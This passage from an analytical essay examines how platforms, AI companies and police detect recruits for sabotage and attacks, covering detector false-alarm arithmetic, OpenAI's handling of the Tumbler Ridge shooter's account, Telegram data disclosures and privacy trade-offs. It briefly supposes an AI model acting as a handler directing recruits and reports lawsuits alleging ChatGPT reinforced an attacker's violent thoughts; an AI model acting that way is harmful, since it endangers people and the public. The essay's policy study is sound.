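| Payment firm | One source paying many strangers | The reason for a payment | A customer can't pay the rent |
| Police | Informants' reports, messages on seized phones | Plots that nobody reports | Surveillance or arrest of an innocent person |
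| Recruit, family and friends | The offer itself, boasting, unexplained money | The real purpose, if the handler lied well | Lost trust and wasted police time |

Payment firms probably have the hardest time detecting recruits, because payments can look ordinary and many recruits are never paid. The $600 that Laken Pavan received for reconnaissance in Poland could have been the price of a used laptop. Friends and relatives have far less data, but they know what is normal for the person. A teacher and a classmate reported Johannes Natland after he talked at a party about money and a death.

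If an AI company's own model were the handler, the company would hold both sides of every conversation. It could notice that ten recruits had received instructions about the same building, which no single recruit could see. But this only helps if someone looks at the records and acts on them. Google allegedly logged 38 flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account and never restricted it.

### Ten harmful errands in a million

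Suppose a detector checks a million errands, ten of which belong to harmful plans. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 10,000 errands, so only one alert in roughly 1,100 is real. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each alert would need about 1,670 hours, most of a working year, to find the nine.

For about half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only one harmless errand in 100,000.

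A second check helps if it uses new information. If reviewers can see what else the account has done, they might dismiss 99% of the false alarms and recognise eight of the nine real ones. That would leave about 108 cases, of which 7% are real. A reviewer who sees only the same request to deliver a parcel will tend to make the same mistakes as the detector.

Checking fewer errands can help even more. Suppose the detector checks only the 1,000 errands that involve taking a package to a police station or an enlistment office, and all ten harmful ones are among them. With the same error rates, it would raise about ten false alarms and nine correct ones. But it would miss attacks elsewhere, such as the one outside the café in Mykolaiv.

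False alarms are also common when people do the detecting. The Moscow Times' *Russia's FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (2026) reports that the FSB's public hotline took almost 147,000 calls in 2025, and that the agency considered almost 16,000 of them significant for an investigation. By the FSB's standard, about 89% of the calls were of little or no use.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

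In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it. They also considered telling the police but found no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote in a letter to Canada's minister for AI.

On 10 February 2026 the account's user, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at a nearby secondary school before killing herself. In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the South Korean lawyer Jeong (정, 2026) puts the number of injured at 27.

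OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). The public learned of the ban later that month from reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

As far as the public knows, nobody directed the attacker, so she wasn't a human proxy. The case matters here because the detector worked and a human reviewed what it found, yet nobody outside OpenAI heard about it. The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public.

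O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started to refine its criteria for going to the police "several months ago", with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will treat the risk as imminent. She said that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account to the police if the company discovered it today.

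If those criteria were already in force before 10 February, rechecking old bans might have alerted the police to this account in time. O'Leary doesn't say whether OpenAI rechecked them. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the alert thresholds.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits that month, and 30 more followed in September. British Columbia has also sued, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). The province wants OpenAI to repay public money spent after the attack and to change how the company handles dangerous conversations.

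The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police, but that management chose only to impose a ban. OpenAI denies that a particular executive was involved. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT accepted and reinforced the attacker's violent thoughts. Jeong points out that nobody has yet proved how specific the conversations were, or whether a report would have prevented the attack. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so it is hard to know what effect a police visit in June would have had.

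OpenAI's internal records could settle some of these questions. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents, but OpenAI is challenging the order, as The Canadian Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a current process in which automated systems flag an account or conversation and trained staff then assess it in context, because a message that looks harmless alone may be part of a worrying pattern. The most serious cases get a deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

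OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But it hasn't said how many led to an arrest, how many concerned innocent people, or how many it made in earlier quarters, so the figure doesn't show how effective the referrals are.

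OpenAI cited two news stories in support, one of them about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Investigators accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Police held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

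This may well have saved a child. It can't be one of the 200 referrals, though, because 54 days before 13 August is 20 June, before the quarter began. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer says OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't tell whether he or the chatbot led the conversation, which is also the central question about Gavalas.

Police also ask OpenAI for user data. From July to December 2025, governments made 309 such requests, and OpenAI classed ten as emergencies. It disclosed data in only one of the ten. In the next six months, the total rose to 794, including 28 emergencies, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These totals cover every kind of crime, so they can't show whether more people are using chatbots to plan attacks.

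OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a scam network apparently based in Cambodia, a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing, and a probably Russian influence operation that had come back after an earlier disruption. That operation's return shows that removing accounts doesn't necessarily stop the people behind them. The February 2026 edition describes a banned user linked to Chinese law enforcement who was involved in covert influence work. None of these cases involved recruiting people for physical attacks.

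OpenAI has promised a community safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. The most useful figures would be how many referrals led police to a real plan and how many led them to someone harmless, but OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing either.

### Telegram's removals and disclosures

Telegram blocked 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, according to *Durov deems GTA 6 less realistic as crime gangs don’t use Telegram* (Ancell, 2026). By its own count, it had blocked almost 25 million more in 2026 by early September, of which 173,437, or 0.7%, were related to terrorism. Telegram doesn't publish a separate figure for channels that recruit saboteurs or gunmen.

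The 2026 total works out at about 36 million for a full year, somewhat fewer than in 2025. Removal counts don't show whether this is because there was less to remove, Telegram was looking less hard, or fewer banned users were starting again.

Disclosures to the police are more useful because they can identify a person. French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, partly because the company had refused to help with a child abuse investigation. A month later he announced that Telegram would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify an internet connection) of suspects in response to valid legal requests (Fortune (2024)).

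The effect in the United States was large. 404 Media's *Telegram Hands U.S. Authorities Data on Thousands of Users* (2025) reports that Telegram fulfilled 14 American requests for user data in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 in the whole year, so it fulfilled 886 in the last three months. 404 Media's *Telegram Gave Authorities Data on More than 20,000 Users* reports that Telegram gave authorities worldwide data on 22,777 users in the first quarter of 2025, up from 5,826 a year earlier.

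In *Here's What Telegram Giving Data to the U.S. Government Looks Like*, Cox (2026) writes that Telegram very rarely, if ever, provided data before the arrest. That fits the American figures, but the 5,826 users in early 2024 show that some other countries were already getting data.

Cox also describes a terrorism case in which Telegram sent a short letter with one user's phone number, account number and a single IP address, but no messages. These details can lead police to a recruit in Leicester or Stavanger. They help much less with a handler in Russia, whom European police can't arrest even if they learn his name.

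Latvia's security service told OCCRP in 2024 that it expected Durov's arrest to have no effect on recruitment through Telegram. By IISS's count, Russian sabotage in Europe has kept rising since then, though the disclosures may still have slowed the rise.

### What EU law has changed

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for how online platforms deal with illegal content. It gives authorities an official channel for reporting such content to a platform, but the channel only helps if authorities use it.

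In September 2024, OCCRP and its partners sent Telegram their findings about the channels that advertised Privet Bot. Telegram then blocked the channels for users in several EU countries, though not completely. One channel had advertised Privet Bot at least eight times in a year, but Telegram said no EU authority had ever notified it about the channels under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Telegram also said it normally removes properly reported content within an hour.

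If that is true, reporters found the channels and had them blocked before any regulator used its powers. Police may have had reasons to leave the channels open, such as watching who replied, but nobody has said so.

Three months later, Telegram blocked several Russian state media outlets in the EU, citing the DSA as a reason. Science Feedback's *Telegram takes unprecedented step in blocking Russian media channels* notes that enforcement was incomplete and that the block came two weeks after Science Feedback reported how such outlets were getting around sanctions. In both cases, Telegram acted soon after outsiders publicised or reported a problem. The law probably gave Telegram a reason to comply, but there is little evidence that regulators have used the DSA to find recruiters.

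Telegram is also under pressure outside Europe. In July 2026 an Australian regulator said the company had breached the country's online safety law, according to AFP's *Australian regulator says Telegram breached online safety law* (2026).

### People who report their recruiters

Ukraine has asked the public to help detect recruitment attempts. The SSU runs a Telegram chatbot called "Burn the FSB Agent", where people can report attempts to recruit them. A teenager who gets an offer on Telegram can report it without leaving the app.

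Ukraine's chatbot for reporting Russian recruitment attempts had received more than 5,000 reports by April 2025 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts*, 2025) and over 18,000 by February 2026 (LB.ua, *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports*, 2026). The increase could reflect more recruiting, better publicity or more false alarms.

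The SSU and police also visit schools and universities and hand out officers' personal phone numbers. A few days after one such visit in the Ternopil region, a student told a police officer that someone had tried to recruit her. LB.ua reports that her information prevented a crime and identified the handler. Other campaigns rarely produce such a result, but this is only one case, and the account comes from an SSU adviser who was promoting the programme.

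National figures are less clear. The Security Service of Ukraine's *Звіт про діяльність СБУ 2025* (2026) counts 870 acts of sabotage and terrorism in 2025, almost a third more than the year before, and 262 that officers prevented during preparation. The agency's *'The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor'* (2026) reports more than 300 acts in the first part of 2026, of which the authorities solved 249 and prevented 84.

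If both totals include the prevented acts, the authorities stopped about 30% in 2025 and at most 28% in 2026. The share hardly changed, even though reports to the chatbot more than tripled between April 2025 and February 2026. The monthly number of acts seems to have fallen. The chatbot may have helped by making recruits harder to find, but the apparent fall may also come from different definitions in the two totals. The SSU doesn't say how many of the prevented acts began with a report from the public.

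Reporting depends on the recruit recognising that the offer is suspicious. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) tells people to be wary of easy money and of requests to deliver an unknown parcel, photograph a building or buy certain materials. That advice may not help someone who thinks the request comes from the SSU itself. The agency's *SSU warns* (2026) says the authorities found dozens of attempts by people posing as Ukrainian officers in 2026. LB.ua describes a retired soldier who was so convinced by an impostor that when police detained him, he couldn't believe he hadn't been working for his own country.

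### Where nobody sees the whole plan

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the messaging service can't search it for threats, although the recipient can still show it to the police. No AI company monitors a model that runs on someone's own computer. Removing the model from public websites wouldn't affect copies people already have.

If someone splits a plan between services, each company may monitor its own service well and still miss the plan. For example, a job site might have a request for a photo of a building, a payment firm might have a $20 transfer, and a messaging service might have a request to collect a parcel. The pattern appears only if someone combines the three records. In its February 2026 misuse report, OpenAI says that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform, and that people may use different AI models at different stages.

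Companies already share information about child abuse images. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to an American clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, in the first half of 2026. Telegram checks public images against a database of known abuse material, part of which comes from outside organisations. No comparable clearing house seems to exist for reports of suspicious errands.

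A system for sharing suspicious requests would be much harder to run than one for sharing known abuse images. Software can recognise the file of a known abuse image, which is illegal wherever it appears. But a request to photograph a building is nearly always lawful, and two requests for the same photo may share only the address. Sharing suspicions could also spread mistakes. If a job site wrongly flagged a customer and told a bank and an AI company, all three might close the person's accounts, each treating the others' decisions as confirmation.

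A narrower exchange would avoid much of this. After an attack, police could give companies the details of the accounts the handler used, and the companies could look for other people who had been in touch with those accounts. Because the search would start from a known crime, far more of the matches should be real. It would come too late for the first victims, but handlers such as Earl's often order further attacks.

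### The privacy objection

Wider monitoring would expose many people's private thoughts to find a few attackers. People tell chatbots about their anger, illnesses and fantasies, and nearly everyone a broad detector flagged would be innocent. OpenAI has acknowledged that police visits can be distressing. Some users would stop talking openly, including people who might otherwise have accepted help.

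Governments could also use the same powers for other purposes, such as getting data to find protesters rather than arsonists. In July 2026 Russia announced it was seeking Durov's arrest for alleged "complicity in terrorism", a charge its authorities also bring against people who oppose the war.

The best reply to this objection is that reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have required no wider monitoring. OpenAI had already scanned the conversations, and its staff had reviewed the account and judged it bad enough to ban. Keeping quiet withheld the information from people who might have been able to intervene, without giving the user any privacy from OpenAI. If the concern had proved wrong, the result would have been one unnecessary police visit.

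That seems right for accounts that reviewers have already banned over violence, at least where the police can be trusted to respond with care. It doesn't justify reading more conversations, and it becomes less convincing as companies lower the threshold for reporting, because more of the people they report will be harmless. A referral can also lead to much worse than a police visit, as it did for the Brazilian farmer who spent 54 days in custody.

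Jeong notes that a company may be negligent if it stays silent about a user, but may breach privacy law if it reports them. A company that searches for danger may also take on more responsibility than one that never looked, which gives it a reason not to look. Legislators could reduce these legal risks by protecting companies that follow published criteria in good faith. In return, they could require companies to hand over both sides of the conversation and let an independent body check a sample of decisions, including decisions not to report.

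Reports from recruits raise fewer privacy problems, because the person who received the message chooses to share it. They also work when the message is encrypted, or when the handler is a model that no company hosts. But the recruit has to realise there is something to report, and the courier in Mykolaiv apparently didn't.
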